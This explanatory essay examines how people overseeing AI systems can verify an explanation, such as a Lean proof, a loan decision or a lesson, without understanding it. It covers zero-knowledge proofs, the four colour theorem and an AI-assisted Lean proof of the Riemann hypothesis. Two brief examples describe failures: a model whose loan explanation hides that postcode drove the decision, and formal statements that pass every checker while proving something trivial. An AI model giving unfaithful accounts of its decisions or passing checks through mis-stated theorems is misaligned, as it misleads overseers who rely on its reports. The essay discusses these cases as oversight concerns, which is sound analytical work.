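# Human oversight of AI-generated explanations: the limits of checking correctness without checking comprehension

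## What is the difference between checking an explanation and understanding it?

A person can have a fully checked explanation and still be unable to say why it works, when it would fail or how to use it on the next problem. In human oversight of artificial intelligence, named people are responsible for monitoring, interpreting, approving, correcting or stopping an AI system's work. Much of that work now comes with an explanation, as when a system writes a mathematical proof, gives reasons for refusing a loan or walks a student through a problem, and somebody has to decide what to do with the result. The obvious first step is to check whether the explanation is right. Checking has become very good in some fields, such as mathematics, where AI systems now prove new theorems and software can check a suitably written proof line by line.

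Correctness is a property of the output. It means that the proof is valid, the answer is true, or the account of a model's behaviour is accurate. Verification is any procedure, human or mechanical, that establishes correctness. Comprehension, or understanding, is a state of the reader, who shows it by justifying steps, summarising, predicting, spotting errors and applying the idea elsewhere. A valid proof is correct for every reader, but only some may understand it.

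The distinction is much older than AI. Aristotle separated demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". Both are logically sound, but Aristotle held that only the second kind explains anything (*Mathematical Explanation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). In the seventeenth century, Arnauld and Nicole complained that Euclid was "more concerned with convincing the mind than enlightening it" (quoted in Bogomolny, *Proofs Without Words*, 1998).

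### One fact, two proofs

The sum of the first n odd numbers is always n². Starting from 1, the running totals are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.

The textbook proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² uses induction. The statement holds for n = 1, since 1 = 1². Suppose it holds for some number k, so that 1 + 3 + … + (2k − 1) = k². The next odd number is 2k + 1, and adding it to both sides gives k² + 2k + 1 on the right, which is (k + 1)². So whenever the statement holds for one number, it holds for the next, and since it holds for 1, it holds for every positive whole number. NRICH, a mathematics site for schools, has almost exactly this proof from a pupil in Muscat.

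The other proof uses only dots, starting with one. Adding an L-shaped layer of three dots around it makes a 2 by 2 square, and adding a layer of five makes a 3 by 3 square. Growing a k by k square to the next size takes k dots along one side, k along the other and one in the corner, which is 2k + 1, the next odd number. Mathematicians usually credit this picture to Nicomachus of Gerasa, who wrote around 100 CE.

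Both proofs are correct, and they share the same main idea, the identity (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, as Sangwin and Tanswell (2023) point out in *Developing new picture proofs…*. A checker who cared only about correctness would have no reason to prefer either.

The sum 1 + 2 + … + n + … + 2 + 1, which climbs to n and comes back down, also equals n². For n = 4, it is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 16. A reader with the square of dots in mind can see why by cutting it along its diagonals instead of into layers. In the two squares below, each number shows which layer or diagonal a dot belongs to.

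```
layers         diagonals
1 2 3 4        1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4        2 3 4 5
3 3 3 4        3 4 5 6
4 4 4 4        4 5 6 7
```

A four-by-four square of dots can be divided into layers of 1, 3, 5 and 7 dots, or into diagonals of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both add up to sixteen, and the two totals also match in a square of any other size.

A reader who has only the induction gets no such hint. The new sum can also be proved by induction, because going from k to k + 1 adds k + 1 and another k, which again makes 2k + 1. But to write that proof, the reader must already suspect the answer, and nothing in the algebra for the odd numbers suggests looking at the new sum.

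Induction may sometimes explain why a formula is true, and pictures may not always do so. Miller (2012), in *On Proofs Without Words*, says roughly that induction proves the related formula for 1 + 2 + … + n, while the picture lets a student see why it is true. Philosophers disagree about whether this contrast holds in general. Marc Lange argues that proofs by induction are generally not explanatory, because explaining by induction is circular. Dougherty (2018), in *What inductive explanations could not be*, replies that the two rival explanations in Lange's argument are one explanation presented in two ways. Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg (2013), in *Explanation by induction?*, make a qualified case that induction can explain.

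Miller notes that a strict formalist will not accept a drawing as a proof for every n, because it has a fixed number of dots. Not every reader sees what a drawing shows, either. Sangwin and Tanswell showed students another picture, in which four copies of the odd-number sum fit together into a square of side 2n. They report, in passing and without giving figures, that adding two sentences of explanation made a significant difference to how much the picture helped. This is an example of comprehension changing while the mathematics stays equally correct.

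Conversely, a person can understand an idea and still write an incorrect proof of it. When the same two authors each turned one of their picture proofs into algebra, one of the translations worked only for even n. Its author plainly understood the idea but missed the error, which a reader caught.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Understanding can perhaps be defined without appealing to a feeling of insight. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) argues that it consists of abilities to reason. Someone who understands a proof can justify each inference, and can also rediscover the proof and find others like it. Avigad observes that a teacher asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will probably describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can state and apply. Understanding a concept means having a set of such abilities, and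 we expect fewer of them from a student than from an expert.

Checking steps is only one part of understanding an explanation. Mathematicians often verify a proof line by line and still feel that they have not fully understood it. Henri Poincaré thought that most people who study a proof also want to know why its steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another".

One worry about this account is that performance can mislead, since a well-drilled student may carry out a calculation and grasp very little of it. Researchers in mathematics education therefore separate procedural knowledge, which is enough for calculation, from conceptual knowledge, which lets a student use a procedure in unfamiliar settings. Avigad thinks this view treats abilities too much as outward signs, and that describing them in more detail could explain the performance itself. In practice, the worry is mainly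 a reason not to rely on a single test. Working out the diagonals unprompted is much better evidence of understanding than reciting the induction, which is why good tests of comprehension include new problems.

The account also makes "understands" vague and dependent on context, which Avigad accepts. Therefore, a claim that an overseer understands an AI system's output means little until somebody lists what the overseer should be able to do.

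Knowing something requires less than understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding gives the example that a person can know it is raining just by opening their eyes, while knowing very little about why. A person can also know something because a reliable person said so. If a mathematician tells a friend that the first hundred odd numbers add up to 10,000, the friend now knows it. Philosophers who write on testimony commonly hold that understanding does not pass so directly from one person to another. The mathematician can add the reasons, but the friend still has to put them together before they can use them.

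### Formal proofs and the four colour theorem

Software can now replace the reliable friend. A formal proof is a finite list of statements in a formal language, each of which is an axiom, an assumption, or a consequence of earlier statements under a fixed rule. The rules depend only on the form of the symbols, so a program can apply them without any information about what the symbols mean. A proof assistant is software that checks such proofs and helps people, and now AI systems, write them. Lean is the proof assistant most used for AI-generated mathematics.

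In proof assistants such as Lean, a small core program called the kernel does the final checking, so trusting a very long proof means trusting a much shorter piece of code. Researchers have found bugs in kernels, including Lean's, and developers have fixed them. Somebody must also confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, since the kernel checks only that the proof fits the statement. With those reservations, this is about as strong as verification gets. It also suits machine learning. Lean gives a clear signal when a proof succeeds, so Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system could learn to construct proofs in Lean with no human judging its attempts. However, formal proofs can be excessively long, and Avigad reports that many authors have noted that they do not convey the understanding that ordinary written proofs do.

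Mathematicians had this argument half a century ago over the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1852 Augustus De Morgan wrote that a student had asked him for "a reason for a fact which I did not know was a fact". According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), Alfred Kempe announced a proof in 1879. He supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one, which must contain at least one of six simple arrangements of regions. He argued that each arrangement is "reducible", meaning that one can remove it, colour the rest of the map with four colours, and then put it back by swapping colours, without needing a fifth. So the smallest five-colour map cannot exist. The argument was elegant and easy to follow, and it stood for 11 years, until Percy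 Heawood found that the colour-swapping can fail when a region has five neighbours.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken made Kempe's plan work in 1976. They had 1,482 arrangements instead of six, far too many to reduce by hand, so they used the University of Illinois's computers. They later wrote that mathematicians who had not followed the work were "rather dismayed".

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko offered an argument to support the dismay over the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem. He held that a traditional proof convinces mathematicians, and that they can survey it and formalise it. As *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument, the four colour proof convinces, and mathematicians could formalise it, but no person could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime. Confidence in the theorem therefore rests partly on evidence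 about how machines behave, much as in an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed the meaning of "proof".

In 1980, Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with its verification. He held that a good mathematician's complex argument is still a proof in the old sense if one person cannot follow it, and so is a computer's argument that nobody can follow. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied the same year that calculation is partly empirical whoever does it, so the computer had brought nothing new. Secco and Pereira add that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean checking every step and sometimes to mean taking in the whole at a glance. They borrow O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the capacity to check the steps one by one, and global surveyability, the possibility of grasping why those steps are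 enough to prove the theorem.

Teller seems right that correctness does not depend on whether anybody can follow the text. But that does not settle the global question, and the later history of the theorem supports this. A *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) proposed using more computing to make the proof more "intelligible and convincing", through a single run of a program whose correctness a proof checker could confirm. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, now Rocq, which made the result convincing but did much less to make it intelligible. A team had already cut the arrangements to 633 in a new proof in 1997, but one of its members, Robin Thomas, still described the result as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*.

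In March 2026 another team posted a proof with 8,202 arrangements, more than any earlier proof. It still brought some understanding, including a much faster method for colouring maps and new facts about the structure of the networks behind them. Carsten Thomassen, one of its authors, told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof without a computer. William Thurston, whom Avigad quotes, had interpreted the original controversy in a similar way. He thought people had little doubt that the theorem was true but also wanted to understand the proof.

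### Three kinds of AI explanation

Tymoczko was asking about proofs. AI systems also explain their own decisions and teach people, and "correct" means something different in each case.

| Kind of explanation | It is correct when | A reader who understands it can |
|---|---|---|
| An argument for a claim, such as a proof | the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them | justify the steps, find a gap, adapt the argument |
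| An account of why a model decided as it did | it accurately reflects what drove the decision (researchers call this faithfulness) | predict what the model will do in a new case |
| A lesson for a learner | its facts and worked steps are right | solve a new problem without help |

The same explanation can serve as an argument, an account of how a decision was made, and a lesson, and it can be correct in one of these senses but false in another. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and outputs the explanation that the applicant's debts are large for their income and that such borrowers often default. This may be a sound argument for the rejection, but it is a false account of the decision if the model actually rejected the application because of the applicant's postcode. A trainee might still learn something true about lending from it.

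Different kinds of explanation need different checks. A proof assistant can establish whether an argument written in a formal language is correct. To check an account of a model's decision, researchers have to experiment on the model, for instance by changing the postcode in the input and seeing whether the answer changes. An expert can check a lesson by reading it, but somebody has to test the learners to find out whether they learned from it.

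## Why can a correct proof tell its reader nothing but that the theorem is true?

When Lean accepts a proof, a person who sees only the verdict learns that the theorem is true, but reading the proof would normally teach them more. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) give the example of a network with a tour that visits every point exactly once. The obvious way to prove that such a tour exists is to show one, which gives the reader the tour as well as the fact that it exists. The three computer scientists asked how much of this additional knowledge a proof has to reveal. For some statements the answer is none, and they called proofs that reveal none of it zero-knowledge proofs. These are the extreme case of correctness without comprehension, because they are designed to convey only that a statement is true.

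### Colouring a graph with locked boxes

The best-known example comes from *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991). A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines called edges. A three-colouring gives each point one of three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. Not every graph has one, and finding one for a large graph can be extremely hard. Suppose a prover has found a three-colouring and wants to convince a verifier that it exists without revealing the colouring. They repeat the following round many times.

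1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that all the red points might become green, the green ones blue and the blue ones red. The prover puts each point's new colour in a locked box marked with that point's number, and hands over all the boxes without the keys.
2. The verifier picks one edge at random.
3. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge.
4. The verifier opens both boxes. If the colours match, or a key does not fit, the verifier rejects the claim. Otherwise they start again with new boxes and a new shuffle.

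On a computer, encryption does the job of the boxes.

If the graph has no three-colouring, at least one edge must be wrong, however the prover fills the boxes. In a graph with E edges, the verifier picks a wrong edge with probability at least 1/E in each round, so a cheating prover survives k rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/E)^k. With 100 edges, this upper bound is 99% for one round, about 37% for 100 rounds and about 0.004% for 1,000 rounds. Goldreich and colleagues use E² rounds, which is 10,000 here and lowers the bound to less than one in 10^43.

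In each round the verifier sees only a random pair of different colours. If the prover didn't reshuffle the colours before each round, the verifier could collect them edge by edge and piece together the whole colouring.

### Why the verifier learns nothing else

A dishonest verifier might still choose the edges strategically and extract more than the prover intended. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a different protocol with this weakness, in which the verifier sends the prover a list of numbers and the prover replies which of them are squares in modular arithmetic. An honest verifier already knows the answers because it constructed the numbers, but a dishonest one can include a number that it did not construct, such as 42, and perhaps learn something new.

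Their definition of zero knowledge therefore covers every verifier with a realistic amount of computing power, including those that break the rules. It requires that the verifier could have computed on its own whatever it sees during the proof. Goldreich and colleagues show that the colouring protocol meets this requirement by describing a program, called a simulator, that produces a convincing record of the conversation without having a colouring.

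The simulator starts each round by guessing which edge the verifier will pick. It puts two different random colours in the boxes at the ends of that edge and zeros in all the other boxes. Then it runs the verifier's program to see which edge the program picks. If the guess was right, the simulator opens the two boxes and keeps the round. Otherwise, it deletes the attempt and tries again. The verifier cannot see into the boxes, so its choice cannot depend on the guess, and with 100 edges the guess succeeds about once in 100 attempts. A fake record of 1,000 rounds takes around 100,000 attempts, which a computer can do quickly.

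If the encryption is secure, no practical test can distinguish the fake record from a real one. The verifier therefore can't work out anything from the real record that it couldn't have worked out from a fake it made alone, so the real record doesn't help it find the colouring.

The verifier is convinced, even though anyone could forge the record, because the prover locked the boxes before hearing which edge to open. A simulator forges a record by throwing away its failed attempts, which a prover facing a live verifier cannot do. Because the record could be forged, the verifier cannot use it to persuade a third person, which explains the title of a talk by Blum (1986), *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*.

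### Certificates for Lean proofs

Blum's talk was about ordinary proofs in a system of logic. A program can quickly check whether a text is a valid formal proof, and Goldreich and colleagues showed that, if secure encryption exists, any statement with quickly checkable evidence has a zero-knowledge proof. In principle, a mathematician can therefore convince the world that a theorem has a formal proof of some reasonable length without revealing anything else about the proof.

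Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) have since built this for Lean. Their system, *zkPi*, replaces the live questions with a short certificate that anyone can check. It produced certificates for 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in its main mathematical library, within 4.5 minutes per theorem. A certificate reveals which inductive definitions the proof uses, but little else about it.

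Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, ran an existing Lean checker inside a general zero-knowledge system. The method is slow, taking about 16 minutes to produce a zero-knowledge certificate for the theorem that n + m = m + n, whose proof Lean checks in 2.6 milliseconds. The Lean proofs of the three theorems they tried ranged from 3 to 61 kilobytes, while each certificate was about 4 kilobytes. A reader can't learn anything about the argument from the certificate, including how long the argument is.

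They also report a case in which certificates of this kind failed. Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of encryption, without publishing the algorithm. The security company Trail of Bits then found bugs in Google's checking code and produced a certificate that passed verification for an even faster algorithm, which it did not have. Someone with only the forged certificate had nothing else to examine, whereas a description of the algorithm would have let them ask how it worked. Comprehension can therefore serve as a second check when the verification software is at fault.

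### An open proof that nobody has time to read

Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, a long Lean proof hides nothing. Anyone may inspect any step, but inspecting them all would take too long. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, give the example of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. A few hundred printed pages became roughly half a million lines of formal code, and the proof assistant expanded these into hundreds of millions of elementary inferences. At 1,000 inferences an hour, which Yu and Jia consider a generous reading speed, 500 million would take about 250 years of full-time work.

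An open proof and a zero-knowledge certificate can look the same to a human reader on a deadline, who learns from either one only that the theorem is true. But someone else, perhaps another AI system, could still recover the content of the open proof and rewrite it in a shorter or better organised form, whereas nobody can recover a proof from the certificate with any realistic amount of computing.

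Some proofs may be impossible to simplify. Yu and Jia cite results in logic showing that some true statements have only long proofs within a given formal system, and they think it plausible that AI provers are already producing such proofs. They may be right, but their evidence is weak. A long proof shows only that its author did not find a shorter one, and a stronger formal system sometimes allows a far shorter proof of the same statement. Their own example, Hales's proof, also counts against them, because it began as a few hundred readable pages.

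Yu and Jia propose that every proof should come in versions suited to the time and effort each reader can give, with a limit on how far a version may depart from the original. They concede that nobody has an agreed measure of such departures. A more basic problem is that their sketched implementation shortens a proof by replacing its deeper branches with cryptographic hashes, short codes that identify the missing text. A hash lets a computer confirm that nobody has tampered with the omitted part, but a reader can't learn the argument from it. The short version could therefore suit the reader's time and effort and still tell them little more than that the theorem is true.

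### How can deduction inform anyone?

A reader with unlimited time and perfect memory would not need a proof, because the theorem already follows from the axioms. This has long puzzled philosophers. On one standard theory, which Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel set out in the 1950s, a statement is informative to the extent that it rules out possibilities. The conclusion of a valid argument rules out no possibility that the premises left open, so valid deduction, and therefore any proof, seems to convey no information. Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction".

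A sudoku puzzle has the same feature. In a properly made puzzle, the printed numbers determine every empty cell, so the completed grid rules out no possibilities that those numbers hadn't already ruled out. People still have to work to find it, and some fail.

Hintikka answered by distinguishing depth information, which deduction never increases, from surface information, which it can increase. Surface information increases when an argument has to bring in objects that do not appear in the premises. An example is Euclid's proof, which Avigad goes through, that an exterior angle of a triangle is larger than either of the opposite interior angles. The proof adds the midpoint of one side and another point outside the triangle. Neither point appears in the theorem, and a person who knows all the axioms may never think of them.

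Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected in 2009 that this answer leaves out propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Propositional arguments bring in no new objects, so on Hintikka's account they are still uninformative, yet finding out whether a long one is valid can take an enormous amount of work. D'Agostino and Floridi looked instead at temporary assumptions. In an easy sudoku, each new number follows directly from those already on the grid. In a hard one, the solver may have to suppose that a cell contains a 4, follow the consequences to a contradiction, and conclude that it does not. Sometimes this takes a second supposition inside the first. D'Agostino and Floridi called the content of these suppositions "virtual information", because the solver uses it without actually having it. They graded arguments by how deeply the suppositions nest. The work is manageable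 at any fixed depth but grows quickly with each extra level.

Both accounts link what a deduction conveys to the work it saves. This link fits long formal proofs well, where each step is trivial but choosing the steps and keeping track of them is hard. Neither account measures how much a particular reader gets from a particular text.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a measure. They begin with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, these messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. An ordinary reader gets nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use:

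```
I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log f[x](y)
             over all methods f in V
```

X is the text, Y is whatever the reader wants to predict, and ∅ means having no text. The term f[x](y) is the probability that method f assigns to the true answer y given the text x. With base-2 logarithms, a reader who is certain of the right answer scores 0 bits, one who gives it a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one who gives it 1/4 scores 2 bits. The usable information is how much the text lowers the reader's best average score.

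Suppose a reader sees a series of numbers, each the product of two two-digit primes, and has ten seconds to predict the last digit of each number's smaller prime. Two-digit primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so without seeing the number, the reader can do no better than give each digit a probability of about 1/4, which leaves about 2 bits of uncertainty. Seeing 8,051 hardly helps. Its final 1 can come from 1 × 1, 3 × 7, 7 × 3 or 9 × 9, so all four digits remain possible, and most people cannot factorise 8,051 in ten seconds. If the other numbers help as little, the uncertainty stays near 2 bits, and the usable information is close to 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

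Now somebody rewrites each number as a product, so that 8,051 becomes 83 × 97. The reader answers "3" with certainty, and the usable information rises to 2 − 0 = 2 bits. The rewriting has added no fact about the number, since 8,051 has only one factorisation into primes. A different reader might not have needed it, having noticed that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7).

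The data processing inequality, a basic result of Shannon's theory, states that processing a text cannot increase the information it carries about something else. The gain in usable information does not contradict this, because processing "can only make existing information more usable", as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains for the data that train language models. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes how an encoding can have high total information but low usable information because its form is too complicated for the model that reads it. A formal proof of several hundred million steps presents much the same problem to a human reader.

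Mathematicians often revise a finished proof substantially to make it easier to understand. Avigad notes that they separate out definitions and lemmas, much as software engineers reorganise working code. In the nineteenth century, Richard Dedekind published four versions of his proof of a single theorem about factorisation. Avigad compares the reader to a worker assembling a machine at a small table. The worker needs the same parts however they are delivered, but can manage if they arrive in groups and the finished pieces go back on the shelf.

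The formula also shows why a text can let readers verify a theorem without helping them understand it, because the result depends on what the reader wants to predict. If Y is whether the theorem is true, a zero-knowledge certificate works about as well as the best textbook proof. If Y is the solution to the next problem, the certificate gives the reader only the fact that the theorem holds, while the textbook proof may help a good deal more.

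Applying this measure to people requires caution. Xu and colleagues tested it on machine learning tasks, such as reconstructing networks of genes, where they could choose the set of methods V. Nobody can list the methods in a person's head, and those methods change as the person learns. The definition also assumes that a reader can always ignore the text, so usable information can never be negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the corresponding quantity can be negative in individual cases, when a model would have predicted better without the input. People may well be worse than models at ignoring an explanation that misleads or confuses them.

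### Rav's argument that proofs carry methods

In a 1999 essay, *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, Yehuda Rav argued that truth is only a small part of what mathematicians want from a proof. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, retells the essay's central thought experiment, in which Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that answers "true" or "false" to any properly formulated mathematical question. Such a machine is impossible, because no procedure can decide every mathematical question. But if proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians with access to PYTHIAGORA could stop proving things and let the machine settle their conjectures.

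Rav thought that this would destroy much of mathematics, because proofs also contain methods, constructions and connections to other problems that mathematicians later use. One of his examples was Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved it when Rav wrote, but the attempts had already produced methods that number theorists use elsewhere. An answer of "true" from PYTHIAGORA in 1900 would not have given mathematicians any of those methods.

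Mathematical practice gives Rav considerable support. As Enayat observes, mathematicians regularly look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true. A second proof may introduce a technique that works elsewhere, or remove an unnecessary assumption. Looking for new proofs would be hard to explain if a proof only certified that its theorem is true, except perhaps as a precaution against errors in the first proof.

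Zero-knowledge proofs make part of the thought experiment real. Once somebody has proved a theorem, a certificate does what PYTHIAGORA would do and also provides evidence that the answer is right. A reader can therefore learn that the theorem is true without learning any of the methods used to prove it, which Rav could only suppose.

Enayat calls Rav's oracle "technologically modest" beside current AI systems, which can suggest lemmas, offer alternative explanations and write large parts of a proof. Rav's argument is therefore no reason to dismiss a proof because a machine wrote it, since people can learn methods from such a proof if they can read it. Enayat nevertheless speculates that certified proofs will multiply much faster than people can absorb them, a concern that the mathematician Terence Tao also raised in 2026. The essay offers no data on how often people learn new methods from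 machine proofs.

### Steiner's account, and the objection that it depends on the reader

Rav's argument leaves open which proofs convey the most. Mark Steiner proposed an answer in 1978 by separating explanatory proofs from those that merely establish their theorems. On his account, an explanatory proof lets the reader see that the result depends on a "characterizing property" of an object in the theorem, a property that distinguishes the object from others in its family. If the reader substitutes another member of the family and keeps the idea of the proof, the theorem changes in a corresponding way.

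Avigad gives a pair of proofs on which to try this out, although not for that purpose. The theorem is that if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². One proof is a line of school algebra:

```
(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²
```

Anyone can confirm this by multiplying out both sides. Avigad comments that the calculation leaves the result mysterious, and it does not show where the right-hand side came from.

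The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. The norm of such a number is a² + b², so every sum of two squares is a norm. The norm of a product equals the product of the norms, so the theorem follows. In the example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, whose norm is 4² + 7² = 65. The method also explains why 65 has a second expression as a sum of two squares. Changing 3 + 2i to 3 − 2i leaves its norm at 13, but the product becomes 8 − i, and 8² + 1² is also 65.

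The proof by norms seems to meet Steiner's requirement. Replacing i with a number whose square is −2 changes the norm to a² + 2b². The same argument then proves a new theorem, that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. For instance, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product, 33, is 1² + 2 × 4².

But a reader who is good at algebra can adapt the one-line proof too. Changing the sign of d in the identity gives 65 = 8² + 1², and putting in a few 2s gives the theorem about a² + 2b². A reader who has never met complex numbers will get nothing from norms and will be better off with the algebra. Whether a proof is explanatory seems to depend on who is reading it. Michael Resnik and David Kushner made a similar objection in 1987, arguing that a proof explains only as an answer to some question, and that different people want different questions answered.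 In 2005, Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu gave another kind of counterexample, a proof about infinite series that mathematicians had regarded as explanatory but that does not fit Steiner's description.

The objection seems to succeed against Steiner, at least if he meant that a proof explains or fails to explain regardless of who reads it. It also affects Rav's view, because a proof contains a method in the way that 8,051 has the factors 83 and 97, and how much a reader can extract depends on their time and knowledge. Rav's main point still holds, though, because an intelligible proof gives many readers a method, while a bare verdict doesn't give one to any reader, not even an expert.

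How well a proof explains a theorem depends on the reader, but once we specify the readers and the task, how much the proof helps them is a question of fact. Nutritional requirements also vary from person to person, and doctors can still be wrong about them. To compare the two proofs about sums of squares, for example, a teacher could give each proof to a separate group of students with the same background, then ask both groups what happens with a² + 2b².

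## What was checked, and what was understood, in the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis is probably the most famous theorem whose proof mathematicians have verified before understanding it. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis states that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every input at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that, as a result, the number of primes below any limit stays about as close to the predicted number as it could.

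On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. That is roughly seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, and only one of the files had any comments. Alpöge published no readable paper, and he admitted in the note that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

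Alpöge also wrote that the prose version was over 250,000 pages long. Three days later he said on X that this figure was a joke, and that he had made the text as long as he could because it was going to be unreadable anyway. He added that most of it was probably unnecessary. The real length is about 60,000 pages, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

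Lean users already had a procedure for claims like this one. Eight days before the release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one that an AI system has written. As criteria, they come to this:

1. The formal statement says what the informal theorem says.
2. The code compiles.
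3. The theorem that the code proves is that formal statement.
4. The proof is valid.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that Alpöge's proof met all four requirements, and expressed "full confidence" that it was correct. Software can determine whether code compiles, whether two formal statements match and whether a proof is valid, but somebody who understands the hypothesis has to read the formal statement to check that it expresses the hypothesis correctly.

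### Reading the statement

A formal statement can look right but be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c. This version is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles because stating something false is not an error in Lean, though any attempt to prove it would fail.

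The proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses a definition that was already in Mathlib. For every complex number s, if the first three conditions in this table hold, the last must also hold.

| In Lean | In words |
|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | the zeta function is zero at s |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not −2, −4, −6 or any further negative even number |
| `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1 |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | the real part of s is 1/2 |

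Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the conditions one at a time to show what each is for. Without the second condition, s = −2 is a counterexample, since the zeta function is zero there and the real part of −2 is not 1/2.

The third condition excludes s = 1. The zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's version takes the value (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant. This value has no mathematical meaning and appears only because the construction divides by zero at 1 and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. When David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it did not exclude s = 1, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the meaningless value had happened to be 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would have been false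 even if the hypothesis itself were true. The value is not 0, so the extra condition changes nothing, but recognizing the possible problem required knowing how the zeta function behaves at 1.

A mistake that makes a statement true and easy to prove is worse than one that makes it false, because nobody can prove a false statement. Suppose somebody had defined the zeta function so that it always equals 1. It would have no zeros, so the claim that all its zeros have real part 1/2 would hold trivially. A one-line proof would compile, match its statement and pass every checker, but the theorem would have nothing to do with primes. *Lean Atlas*, which proposes that humans take responsibility for checking the meaning of definitions, calls this kind of failure "semantic hallucination".

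Nobody had to read 17 million lines to rule it out here, because the release proves five theorems whose statements take up about twenty lines. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that critics had flagged vacuous definitions in the middle of the code. Such definitions would be alarming in a textbook, but the final statement does not mention them, and the checkers confirm that it follows from the axioms, however strange the intermediate steps.

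The twenty lines depend on other definitions in Mathlib, and there is good evidence that these behave as intended. In the project that produced them, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), Loeffler and Stoll also proved Dirichlet's theorem, a well-known result about primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ... A badly wrong definition would probably have broken that proof.

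Fewer people had reviewed the statements that Alpöge's release added to Mathlib's. These statements extend the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that Dirichlet used to study such sequences. One covers zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland shows that this statement would have been false if it had also allowed a real part of exactly 0, because some of these functions have zeros there.

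Other theorems are much harder to read. Axiom, an AI company, has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The theorem's statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them, and the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence that the list does not leave out a group, since an incomplete list would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against a definition so loose that it admits groups it should exclude, because a looser list is easier to prove complete.

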